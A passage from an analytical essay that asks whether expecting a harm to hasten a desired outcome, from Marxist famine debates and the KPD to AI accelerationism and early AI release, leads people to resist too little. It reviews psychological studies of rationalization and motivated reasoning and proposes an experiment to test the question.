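Engels also weakened the reason for the vote. He wrote that if a country chose protection to prevent a socialist revolution, this "will not hurt the prospects of socialism in the least". He argued that protection creates manufacturers, who need workers, so either policy would produce the class that was going to overthrow capitalism. He thought the choice would hardly affect how long capitalism had left. If so, Δ is close to zero, and a socialist can support whichever policy hurts workers less without delaying the revolution.

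Marx had made a more general claim in 1847, in a book attacking the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Proudhon wanted to keep the good side of each economic institution and remove the bad side. Marx replied that the bad side is what moves history forward, "by providing a struggle". He argued that if economists in the feudal age had removed serfdom, privilege and disorder, they would have removed everything people were fighting about, and the class that eventually replaced the feudal lords would never have developed.

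On Marx's account, an evil brings about historical change because people fight it. Serfs who waited for serfdom to discredit itself would have put up no struggle. His argument therefore gives revolutionaries no reason to stop resisting, though it gives them some reason to distrust painless reforms.

### "The worse, the better"

The argument from suffering is often linked to the slogan "the worse, the better", whose origin is uncertain. New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolai Chernyshevsky* reports only that Chernyshevsky, a leader of the Russian revolutionary movement in the 1860s, has a reputation for using it. He supposedly meant that the poor would be more ready to revolt as their conditions got worse. Because a reputation is weak evidence, it is safer to treat the slogan, like "After Hitler, our turn", as a label that others attached to a position.

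The best-known story of someone acting on the slogan is about Lenin. Famine struck the Volga region in 1891–92, when he was in his early twenties and living in Samara, one of the affected cities. The Hoover Institution states as fact that he thought revolutionaries should organise the destruction of the system that caused famines and leave relief work to others. Much of the detail comes from Vasily Vodovozov, a political exile who helped with relief in Samara and argued with Lenin about it. Vodovozov published his memoir in an émigré journal in Prague in 1925, more than thirty years later.

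*The First Russian Social Democrats at the Origins of the Conception* (Anikina and Folomeev, 2013), a study of how Russian Marxists responded to the famine, quotes Vodovozov's memoir at length. As Vodovozov remembered it, Lenin called the famine a progressive factor and gave both standard reasons. He said it ruined peasant farms and drove peasants into the towns, which created a working class and helped industry grow. He also expected it to make peasants question the social system and lose faith in the tsar, which would make a revolution easier to win. Lenin saw relief as respectable society's attempt to save itself from the upheaval. Vodovozov conceded one point to Lenin, that the relief canteens did encourage people to make peace with the order that had caused the famine.

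Soviet writers disputed parts of this. In 1933 the Marx–Engels–Lenin Institute in Moscow printed a heavily edited version of the memoir, and its editor called the original tendentious. He or she wrote that Lenin didn't mind liberals feeding the hungry and objected only to revolutionaries treating it as their own work. But the editor agreed that Lenin thought relief work politically harmful for himself and his comrades. A. A. Belyakov, a member of the Samara Marxist circle, wrote that Lenin had called the consequences of the famine progressive, not the famine itself.

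Belyakov's distinction is real, because someone can welcome the growth of industry without welcoming hunger. But his other recollections make a charitable reading difficult. He wrote that the Marxists went to every meeting of the relief committee solely to obstruct its work, and Anikina and Folomeev, citing him, report that up to a quarter of its active members left under the Marxists' influence. Vodovozov opposed Lenin and Belyakov admired him, so they had opposite reasons to distort the story. Both describe a campaign against the committee, so there probably was one, but Lenin's exact words about progress are much less certain.

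Lenin later wrote that Social Democrats could not stand by while peasants starved, and that Russian Social Democrats had never disagreed about the need for the broadest possible aid. But Georgi Plekhanov, the senior figure in Russian Marxism, recalled in 1906 that some comrades working in Russia had accused him of betraying his own views after he urged socialists to demand serious help from the state during the famine. He said they were convinced that helping the starving would delay the break-up of the old economy. He named nobody, but Anikina and Folomeev think he had Lenin in mind, among others.

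In an 1893 letter, Nikolai Fedoseev, who had organised the first Marxist circles in Kazan, wrote that he had heard of Marxists in Orenburg who were furious with young people for going to the villages to feed peasants, because this would "obstruct" the creation of capitalism. Whatever Lenin said in Samara, at least some Marxists of the time went from predicting that hardship would bring a benefit to opposing relief.

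Fedoseev thought the Orenburg Marxists were being absurd, and his own Marxism offered a good argument against them. He held that even the most radical measures to help small farmers could not stop capitalism from taking over agriculture. If that is true, a soup kitchen cannot stop it either, and letting peasants starve gains the revolution nothing. Their position required the trend towards capitalism to be strong enough to rely on but weak enough for charity to delay. Engels's preface also implies that people who are sure history is moving towards the outcome they want can relieve suffering in the meantime.

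The Volga region starved again in 1921, when Lenin was running the country, and his government accepted food from the American Relief Administration. Lenin may have changed his mind about relief, but accepting the food is equally consistent with the view Vodovozov attributed to him, because a ruler has good reason to accept relief if it protects the existing order.

### Land and the left accelerationists

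Accelerationism got its current name from one of its critics, Benjamin Noys, in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. He applied it to several French philosophers of the 1970s, whose position he treated as a version of "the worse, the better". In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further and "accelerate the process". They thought capitalism constantly dissolved the customs and ties that shaped what people wanted, then restored order by turning everything into goods for sale. They speculated that this dissolving could go further than capitalism could control.

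Nick Land, a British philosopher, took up this idea in the 1990s at the University of Warwick, where he was the leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. He and the group described capitalism as a process that keeps revolutionising itself and would end with artificial intelligence surpassing and eliminating humanity. In a 2017 essay, Land listed Marx's speech on free trade among the forerunners of accelerationism. But he did not share Marx's hope for a workers' revolution. Marx wanted capitalism to run its course so that something better could replace it, whereas Land is interested in capitalism escaping human control altogether. He later became associated with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement, and favoured states run by chief executives.

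Land therefore does not hold a hastening expectation in the sense used here. The outcome he expects and, at least in much of his writing, celebrates is what most people would call the harm, so he isn't accepting a harm for the sake of a later benefit. Someone who objects to that outcome won't stop resisting it just because they are told it is coming.

He also argues against resisting on the grounds that acceleration keeps shortening the time people have to make decisions, so opposition always arrives too late. This amounts to saying that q is zero. The claim about institutions is serious, since legislatures are often slower than the technologies they try to regulate. But if nobody can affect the process, urging people to speed it up is as pointless as urging them to slow it down. An accelerationist who thinks his own efforts matter has to allow that his opponents' efforts might matter too.

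Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams gave the idea a left-wing form in a 2013 manifesto. They complained that Land had confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves quickly but only within its own limits, and it produces slightly better gadgets when it could be freeing people from work. They proposed taking over capitalist technology and infrastructure to put them to common use, and cited Lenin's remark that socialism was inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering. Their 2015 book, *Inventing the Future*, called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income.

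Left accelerationists keep Marx's argument that capitalism builds what a future society can use, but drop his argument that worsening suffering brings change nearer. The software that runs a warehouse can be useful to a future society even if the owner cuts no one's wages today. A left accelerationist can therefore welcome the software and still fight a wage cut. The argument would count against resisting a harm only where the harm could not be separated from what was being built, and its defenders would have to show this case by case.

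Noys returned to the subject in *Malign Velocities* (2014). He mainly objects that speeding up capitalism is likely to produce more capitalism, since capitalism has long survived disruption and even profited from it. He also thinks that accelerationists romanticise the merging of people and machines and overlook what the work is like for those who do it. He criticises an extreme example, Jean-François Lyotard's 1974 claim that English labourers had enjoyed the destruction of their own bodies in the mines and factories. Noys also cites the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wondered whether revolutions are less like locomotives than like passengers reaching for the emergency brake.

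The Marxist writer Greg Sharzer makes the related criticism that left accelerationism is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society largely by itself. Employers choose machines partly to control workers, so if a movement takes over those machines, workers may remain under some of that control.

Land expects more capitalism to lead to more capitalism, so he could agree with Noys on this point. Srnicek and Williams can reply that they want to redirect technology, and that their programme depends on political organisation because machines will not redirect themselves. That answers both critics well, but it means abandoning most of the forecast. If an organised movement has to redirect technology, acceleration brings the goal nearer only if the movement comes out of it strong enough to act, a weakness that Remmele's plan shared.

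Militant accelerationists on the far right rely on the argument from suffering alone. They believe that ordinary politics cannot give them the white ethnostate they want, that the present order must collapse first, and that racial violence will speed the collapse by forcing people to take sides. They therefore set out to cause harm as a means, rather than merely declining to oppose it. A major gap in their reasoning is that, even if violence did bring down a government, frightened people would usually have many possible protectors, and the theory doesn't explain why they would choose the group that had attacked them.

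### What people who want faster AI are claiming

The word "accelerationist" now often refers to people who want AI development to go faster. Their views vary, and most of them do not expect anything good to come from harm.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement, and the earliest known reference to it is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. He wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. The movement sees artificial general intelligence (AGI) as essential to this. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work. The investor Marc Andreessen endorsed the movement and set out similar views in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. Supporters expect unrestricted progress to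 help solve poverty, war and climate change.

Most AI accelerationists consider the risk of human extinction from AI negligible, and think that if it were real, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a government could. Someone who believes this sees no harm to weigh against the benefits. Andreessen also argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. On that view, the harm from AI (H) is negative, and resisting AI does harm.

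Remmele expected a harmful development to help his cause, whereas most effective accelerationists deny that the harm their critics fear will happen. They may be badly mistaken, but their mistake would be different from his. Changing their minds would take evidence about what AI systems do and how well people can control them, and a history of failed revolutionary forecasts would do little to persuade them. A few are closer to Land, who has expressed support for the movement. The journalist Ellen Huet has drawn attention to Verdon's view that natural selection might lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. If someone finds that prospect acceptable, the disagreement is about values.

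Others accept that fast AI development is dangerous but think it may be worth the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make AI risk a subject of serious study, examined this position in a 2026 paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". He compared developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Someone who cares about their own remaining years might therefore accept a considerable chance of catastrophe for a chance at a much longer life.

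In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the danger contributes nothing to the benefit. A surgeon who could remove the risk from an operation would do so, and a person who accepts the risk still has good reason to reduce it when that requires little sacrifice. For many of the cases he modelled, Bostrom favoured moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His analysis considered only the interests of people who already exist. Giving weight to future generations would generally favour more caution, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe and gain little from having the technology a few years sooner.

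### Job loss as a route to a basic income

Some people predict that job losses from AI will lead governments to adopt a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Elon Musk told an audience in Dubai in 2017 that mass automation would make one necessary, and that he didn't think there would be a choice. On this forecast, governments that would never have adopted the payment in good times will do so when enough people lose their jobs.

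Musk was making a prediction, not telling anyone to welcome layoffs. Others have drawn the opposite practical lesson from much the same forecast. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 US Democratic presidential nomination, promised every adult $1,000 a month and argued for starting the payments before the worst effects of automation arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" that AI would create enough wealth to pay every adult a share, funded by taxes on large companies and land. He warned that most people would end up worse off if policy did not change. Altman's case rests on AI's wealth making the payments affordable, while Musk's forecast rests more on need making them unavoidable.

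The need created by job losses will lead to a basic income only under three conditions. The losses must be too large for ordinary unemployment benefits to handle. Voters must conclude that they need a basic income, when they could instead blame immigrants or foreign competitors, or demand that the government ban the machines that replaced workers. And the people who have lost their jobs must have enough power to make the government pay for it.

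Marx and Engels's answer to that last difficulty does not carry over to AI. Engels thought capitalism would inevitably increase the number of wage workers until they were strong enough to overthrow it. Automation on the scale Musk predicted would reduce their number. Those who lost their jobs would also be unable to strike, like many unemployed German workers in the early 1930s. In a democracy they would still have their votes, an advantage over the German Communists after March 1933, and the votes of a large and angry group might be enough. The evidence is mixed on whether crises usually help the people who hope to use them.

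Even if the forecast is right, it rarely supports leaving the job losses unopposed. Suppose someone values a basic income purely as a remedy for lost jobs. The most it can do is undo the harm, so V can't exceed H. The job losses can't make the payment more than certain, so Δ can't exceed 1. So the rule's H − ΔV is never negative. For this person, preventing the job losses is at least as good as suffering them and being compensated, and it is better whenever the compensation might not come or might not be enough. Their only good reason not to resist is that resistance would be too burdensome or achieve too little.

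The calculation changes for people who want a basic income for its own sake. Srnicek and Williams want people to be free from work, so they would prefer a society where machines have taken most of the jobs and everyone receives an income over the present one. For them, the value of the outcome (V) may be much larger than the harm (H). They still need to believe that the job losses make a basic income substantially more likely, and they could instead campaign for the income first and let automation follow.

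### Releasing AI systems early

"Planning for AGI and beyond", an OpenAI statement that Altman published in February 2023, gave a more cautious argument for moving early. OpenAI expected to create AGI eventually and did not think society could or should stop its development forever, so it preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one. Releasing steadily stronger systems would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. It would also give governments time to write rules and the economy time to adjust while mistakes still did fairly little harm.

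Altman also wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the transition from the first AGI to far more powerful systems to be slow. One reason was what researchers call a compute overhang. If AI developers stopped for several years while manufacturers kept making more and better chips, the developers could use all that hardware at once when they resumed. Capabilities might then advance as much in months as they would have over years of steady development.

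The argument for releasing AI systems early resembles, in one respect, the expectation that harm will hasten a desired outcome. Early systems cause some harm, such as fraud or lost jobs, and part of the benefit is supposed to come from people seeing that harm and preparing for worse. People who hope that an AI accident will serve as a warning rely on a stronger version of the same idea. But a developer that uses the argument is in a different position from the German Communist Party (KPD), because the developer is deciding whether to go ahead with its own project, which requires more justification than declining to resist someone else's plans.

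The benefits of releasing AI gradually don't by themselves support developing it quickly, or opposing those who want to slow it down. The case for gradual change is strong, since a society that has spent several years with weak systems should cope better with a strong one than a society that has never seen any. But a company could release each system only slightly stronger than the last and also wait longer between releases, which would give governments and employers more time to adapt.

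The overhang is the part of the argument that supports faster development, but it assumes that chip production will grow at much the same rate whatever AI developers do, which is doubtful. Popular AI products attract investment and increase demand for chips, which encourages manufacturers to build more factories. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip-making capacity. There may be good reasons to want more chips, but a larger supply also means that more hardware would be available when a later breakthrough comes. Anyone whose main worry is an overhang should want to limit the supply of chips as well as keep development moving.

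The argument also assumes that if one company holds back, others will reach the same point soon afterwards. This is more convincing from a company far behind the leaders than from a leading one, whose releases show competitors what is possible and push them to hurry. If a leading company's restraint would slow the others even a little, q is above zero for that company, and it should still ask whether to slow down, even if it forecasts that AGI is coming.

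Altman's statement allowed for much of this. He wrote that the balance between the benefits of releasing systems and the dangers, such as helping malicious users, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race, could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous release. He also thought it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. A reader who accepted his whole argument in 2023 would therefore have had reason to support early release only while the systems were too weak for their failures to do much harm. After that, the same preference for a gradual transition would have been a reason to slow down.

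## Whether the expectation causes inaction or excuses it

OpenAI stood to profit if people accepted that releasing AI systems early was safer, and the KPD's leaders had reason to like a theory under which their failure to stop Hitler would hardly matter. These interests don't make the forecasts false, but they raise the possibility that each group decided first and would have made a different forecast to support a different decision.

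If a party is too weak to stop a takeover, its members can admit this and live with the fear, and their leaders may have to answer for the weakness. Or they can believe that the takeover will defeat itself, which is more comfortable and makes waiting look like a strategy. This belief is also hard to refute, because nobody can check a claim about the aftermath of a takeover until the takeover has happened. Δ usually has less evidence behind it than any other quantity in the decision rule, so it is the easiest to adjust.

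Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motives affect how people search their memories, build beliefs and weigh evidence. People who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it. But according to Kunda, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. They can usually do this for a forecast that a hated government will ruin itself, because many past governments have done so.

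Rationalization is narrower because it starts from something a person has already done or cannot avoid. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a person who acts and then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often then adjust their real beliefs and desires to match the invented ones.

Correcting the forecast should change what people do only if the belief causes the inaction. If the inaction causes the belief, new allies or a better chance of winning should change both what people do and what they believe. Cushman's last point allows for both causes. A party may do nothing one year because it is weak, adopt a theory to explain its inaction, and do nothing the next year because it has come to believe the theory.

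Historical records rarely show which came first. An experimenter can change one of the two and see whether the other follows.

### How people judge what they expect to happen

People tend to think the things they want are likely. In earlier studies that Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) reviewed in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, ratings of an event's probability and desirability correlated at .40 to .54. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, because people would overrate the chance of what they want. So would rationalization, because people would come to like whatever they thought was coming. To separate the two, Kay and his colleagues varied how probable an event seemed and measured how desirable people found it.

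In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, researchers gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a prediction supposedly made by a group of experts with an excellent record. It said either that Al Gore or George W. Bush would win, by four or eight points, or that they would tie. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's victory would be on a nine-point scale.

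Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely, and a Bush presidency as less desirable when it seemed less likely. Democrats rated a Gore presidency as less desirable as his chances fell. They also rated a Bush presidency as more desirable as his chances rose, but this effect was weaker, with a p-value of .07, just outside the usual cut-off of .05. The test statistic printed beside that p-value, 16.83, is far too large for it, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Independents and undecided voters showed neither tendency.

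The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but its test statistics allow a rough calculation. With the other factors set aside, the experts' prediction accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6% in ratings of Gore. Party accounted for about 40%. A likely defeat therefore led people to rate the other side's candidate somewhat less negatively, but it did not come close to turning opponents into supporters.

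The second study dealt with a weakness of the first. A candidate who is likely to win also has many supporters, so people may simply follow the majority. Kay and his colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large decrease as less attractive when it was less likely. The odds made no difference to how they rated small changes. By the same rough calculation, this interaction between the odds and the size of the change accounted for about 6% of the variation.

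The students probably did not fully believe the odds. When the researchers tested the same wording on 183 other students, raising the stated chance of the change from 20% to 80% raised the average rating of its likelihood only from 4.26 to 6.00 on a nine-point scale. More convincing odds might have had a larger effect. But some students may have inferred that trustees so likely to raise fees steeply had a good reason, which would be a sensible inference rather than a rationalization.

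This is good evidence that people find a serious harm less objectionable when they think it is coming. Under the decision rule, the probability of a harm should not affect whether people resist it, as long as their efforts can change that probability by the same amount. If they respond to a higher probability by deciding that the harm is smaller, they will resist less without good reason. They could make this mistake without any belief about what would follow the harm. Kay and his colleagues did not ask whether anything good would follow from it, and they gave participants no chance to resist it.

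People's response to a restriction may depend on whether they think it can still be avoided. Those who learn that it is certain tend to accept it. If there is a small chance that it won't come into force, people may instead resent it more and value the threatened freedom more highly, which psychologists call reactance. This difference fits the view that people excuse inaction mainly when they think action is hopeless, and it suggests that a party that could still have won would feel less need for a comforting theory.

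### After the change takes effect

Remmele expected workers to rise up once Hitler was in power. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared attitudes shortly before and after several unwelcome changes took effect, and found that people became more accepting of them.

*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science, 2018) describes the three studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed the Tuesday after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles viewed the ban more favourably than people surveyed the Tuesday before. In Ontario, Laurin surveyed smokers twice about how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. Those who took the second survey after the law came into force reported doing less of their smoking there than they had first said. Those who took it just before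 did not change their answers. The smokers who changed their answers seem to have revised their memory of their habits so that the law would appear to affect them less.

In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency became more favourable after he took office, even among people who had wanted someone else to win and people who thought he did badly at the ceremony. The presidency had also come to feel more real to them, which seemed to account for the change. Because Laurin surveyed the same people each time, this result cannot be due to a change in who answered, as the San Francisco result might be.

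If people adapt this way to more serious harms, hastening forecasts become somewhat more doubtful, because they often depend on the harm making people angrier. But a ban on water bottles is much less serious than a dictatorship. Many people can also resist even when average attitudes change little. Millions of Americans joined the Women's March the day after Trump's inauguration. The size of the change in attitudes varies by issue, too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, but attitudes changed less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

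People can also cope with an unwelcome result by refusing to believe it. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (2022) describes a study of the 2020 presidential election. Researchers randomly assigned 1,672 Americans to take a survey either in the week after election day, while the result was unclear, or in the week after the major media had called it for Joe Biden. The survey, which 1,236 people completed, asked who they expected to win and how much they trusted the count. The researchers used dissonance theory to explain why many Republicans came to distrust the count. On this account, distrust eased their discomfort without making them like Biden, but believing that an election was stolen can make people resist more.

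Large replications have tested ideas related to this research, with discouraging results. Kay and his colleagues drew partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In the classic experiments, researchers persuade students to write an essay against their own opinion, then check whether that opinion has moved towards the essay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that many laboratories together repeated a 1983 version of this experiment and did not find the expected effect, possibly because the students did not feel they had freely chosen to write the essay. But Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, also found that much of the older research used samples that were too small, and concluded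 that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. The failed replication does not refute Kay's results, because the people in his studies had not done anything they needed to justify, but it does weaken one reason for expecting those results.

Another failed replication counts more directly against the view that the powerless invent excuses. System justification theory, on which Kay and his colleagues also drew, holds that people tend to defend the social order they live under. Some of its supporters argued that disadvantaged people do this more than others. FORRT's replication database entry *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* reports that Brandt tested this claim in 2013 with data from the United States and many other countries. The average effect was practically zero or ran in the opposite direction. If powerlessness by itself led people to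 excuse their situation, one would expect those data to show some trace of it, although low status is not the same as being unable to resist.

### Whether confidence reduces effort

Studies of rationalization measure what people come to think of a situation they cannot easily change. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) instead measured what people do after they learn that their side is likely to win. The title refers to the belief that others will come to share one's own view. Rogers and colleagues suggested that someone who expects same-sex marriage to become legal within ten years anyway might not bother to attend a rally for it.

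They first showed that the belief is common. They asked 254 Americans about nine subjects, from abortion to mobile phones, and on each one most people (64% to 91%) expected more people to share their preference in the future. In another study, with 602 people recruited through an online work site, Trump's supporters thought that 49% of those taking the survey supported him and that 57% would do so a year later. His opponents thought the share was 37% and would fall to 29%, so at least one group had to be wrong about the direction.

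The belief was also stronger in people who saw their preference as a matter of fact. Rogers and his colleagues asked 277 people to write about why a sensible person might prefer a particular kind of phone. One group wrote about the kind they preferred and the other about the rival kind. In the first group, 85% expected the kind they preferred to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% in the second. If this carries over from phones to politics, a party that regards its doctrine as a science should be especially sure that everyone else will eventually agree.

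In a field experiment on donations, the Democratic Governors Association sent fund-raising e-mails to 660,542 addresses on 30 June 2014 on behalf of Charlie Crist, who was running for governor of Florida. Half the addresses, chosen at random, received an e-mail that showed Crist leading his Republican opponent by 44 to 40, and the other half received one that showed him losing by 41 to 42. Both sets of figures came from actual polls. In a separate test with 352 Democrats, 95% of those who read that a candidate was winning thought he was likely to win the election, compared with 13% of those who read that he was losing.

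Of the people who read that Crist was ahead, 145 (about 0.04%) gave money, compared with 196 (about 0.06%) of those who read that he was behind. The good news therefore reduced the number of donors by about a quarter, but that was a difference of 51 people between groups of more than 330,000 each. Those who read that he was ahead gave $2,954.50 in total and those who read that he was behind gave $4,413, a difference that was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

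Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence of a causal effect than a survey could be, and the outcome was actual donations. But the e-mails differed in the closeness of the race as well as in optimism. A one-point deficit is closer than a four-point lead, and a donor who wants his money to matter has more reason to give in the closer race. Some people may have held back because of a judgement about q, possibly a correct one, that their help would make less difference, rather than because they had grown complacent.

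The experiment also did not test the effect of Remmele's claim to German workers that a Nazi government would bring victory nearer. The e-mails tested the effect of confidence like his, but none said that a Republican victory would help the Democrats in the long run.

### People who expect good to come of catastrophe

Some Christians believe that disasters will precede the return of Christ. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future…*, found that Americans who believed in end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies to limit global warming.

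Their explanation, however, is that people who expect the world to end have a shorter time horizon, so they see less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future. In terms of the decision rule, these believers think the harm (H) is smaller because fewer generations will live to suffer it. This explanation does not require them to welcome the damage or to think that a warmer climate would make Christ return sooner.

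The survey used a broad measure of the belief. Dolan (2013), in *Belief in biblical end-times stifling US climate change action*, quotes Barker and Bearce as writing that 76% of Republicans in their 2006 sample professed a belief in the Second Coming. Many people who profess this belief will not expect the Second Coming in their lifetimes. Because the belief is so common among Republicans, its influence is also difficult to separate from everything else that makes them oppose climate policy.

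The question about climate was also imprecise. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* points out that respondents had to agree or disagree with a single statement that global warming is a problem requiring immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life for future generations. Someone who thinks warming is a serious problem could still reject the statement because he distrusts the government. The article's author, who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians on the subject, did not think the survey could support the conclusion drawn from it.

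Other evidence suggests that people can hold both views of disasters at once. *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, a book on American evangelicals, mentions a 2011 survey in which 67% of white evangelicals took the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times and 52% took it as evidence of climate change. Those figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have accepted both explanations.

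In more recent research, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues asked people how soon the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they personally have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that the main survey had 1,409 American respondents and that the researchers registered their plan in advance.

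About a third of Americans in the research expected the world to end in their lifetimes. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that these people tend to see risks such as climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe than others do, and want to take costly action against them. This counts against the idea that expecting catastrophe simply makes people passive. The expected cause seems to matter more. According to Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, people who blamed humans were willing to take extreme measures to prevent the end, while people who expected a supernatural cause were not. That difference could be reasonable, because human action could not prevent an end brought about by God.

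The survey question about whether the end will be good or bad comes closest to measuring a hastening expectation. But someone who thinks the end of the world will be good may expect the good to come from the end itself, or from God's justice, without thinking that any particular war or epidemic will bring it nearer. Since the survey measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, it cannot show which came first. In an interview that LatestLY republished in *American apocalypse*, Billet said that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate exposure to threats that distress others. He was talking about how people cope, and a person who is less distressed may still work hard to prevent a disaster.

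Some small experiments suggest that people accept predictions of catastrophe partly because they find them comforting. In one, reported by PsyPost, 80 participants read an article about the end of the world and said how far they agreed with it. Those who believed strongly in the soul agreed less if the researchers had first prompted them to think about symbolic immortality, such as living on through their work or children. Another experiment, with 144 participants, used much the same method. If the result is reliable, people who had one source of comfort felt less need for the other, which is what we would see if the expectation were an excuse for inaction. But the researchers measured only agreement with an article and gave participants no opportunity to help prevent a catastrophe.

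A different group wants destruction more directly. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, developed a survey measure of the wish to "burn down" the whole political order in the hope of gaining status. They argue that this wish arises when people who care a lot about status are on the margins of society. In eight studies of people in the United States, this wish strongly predicted how willing they were to share hostile political rumours, even after accounting for partisanship.

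People who hope to gain status from chaos do, in a sense, expect a harmful development to hasten something they want. But someone who wants institutions to fall has no reason to defend them, so by his own standards he is not resisting too little. He is closer to the militant accelerationists than to the German Communists who stayed at home. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*, Petersen and his colleagues cautioned that their results concern the thoughts people are willing to entertain when alone at a computer. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* describes a later study of why people share such material, in which the researchers concluded that the roles of chaos and partisanship may be more nuanced than earlier work had suggested. The study was observational, so it could not establish causes.

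### An experiment that could separate belief from excuse

A better experiment would change only the benefit that people expect from a harm and then see whether they pay to prevent it. Suppose each player starts with $20 and has a 50% chance of losing $10. Each also has a 10% chance of winning a $20 bonus if the loss does not happen. A player can pay $1 to reduce the chance of the loss to 20%. The experimenter randomly assigns players different chances of winning the bonus if the loss does happen.

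| Chance of the bonus after a loss | Δ | Average gain from preventing the loss | Worth paying $1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | $3.00 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.25 | $1.50 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.50 | $0 | No |

Players who stop paying when the bonus chance reaches 60% are behaving sensibly. The informative comparison is between 10% and 35%, because paying is worthwhile at both. If fewer people pay at 35%, the prospect of a benefit is leading some to resist too little, which would support the first view. With about 360 players in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% paying to 60%.

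When players know the exact odds, they have little room to deceive themselves. To test whether inaction produces the belief, the experimenter could replace the stated chance with a record of what happened to earlier players, such as seven bonuses after 20 losses. After all the players estimated the chance of a bonus after a loss, the experimenter would randomly allow half of them to pay for protection, tell the rest they could not, and ask everyone to estimate again. Since both groups would have seen the same evidence, a larger increase among the players who cannot protect themselves would mean that their lack of power is shaping their forecast.

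The experimenter should run this both with and without a reward for accurate estimates. According to Kunda, wanting to be accurate encourages people to use better methods, so a reward might remove much of the bias. If the difference remained even with the reward, it would be more likely that players believed their estimates and were not just saying something cheerful.

In the last step, the experimenter would let the players who had been unable to pay do so. If they now pay as often as the others, their optimism was an excuse that did not make them less willing to pay later. If they pay less often, the experimenter can tell half of them the true chance of the bonus. If that restores their willingness to pay, a belief that began as an excuse had become a cause of inaction. If it makes no difference, they may have got used to doing nothing.

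The main weakness of such a game is that players may not care enough about $10 to rationalize. Kay and his colleagues found rationalization only where people cared about the outcome, so players might judge the odds accurately in the game and still deceive themselves about a dictatorship. A field experiment would have higher stakes. A group campaigning against a real bill could send its supporters one of two truthful messages. Both would give the same account of the bill's harm, its chances of passing and what a donation would do. One would add evidence that passing the bill would cause a backlash and help the group's wider cause, and the other would add unrelated text of the same length. The researchers would count donations and ask some recipients how harmful they thought the bill was and how likely it was to pass, in case the evidence of a backlash had changed those beliefs too.

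If the experiment used an ordinary mailing list, with donation rates as low as those in the Florida campaign, it would need roughly 350,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the same size. Among committed supporters, 10% of whom might give, about 2,000 in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional fall. Finding a willing partner could be harder, because few groups trying to defeat a law will want to tell half their best supporters that losing might help their cause.

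## Parties that expected to gain in Argentina, Chile and Iran

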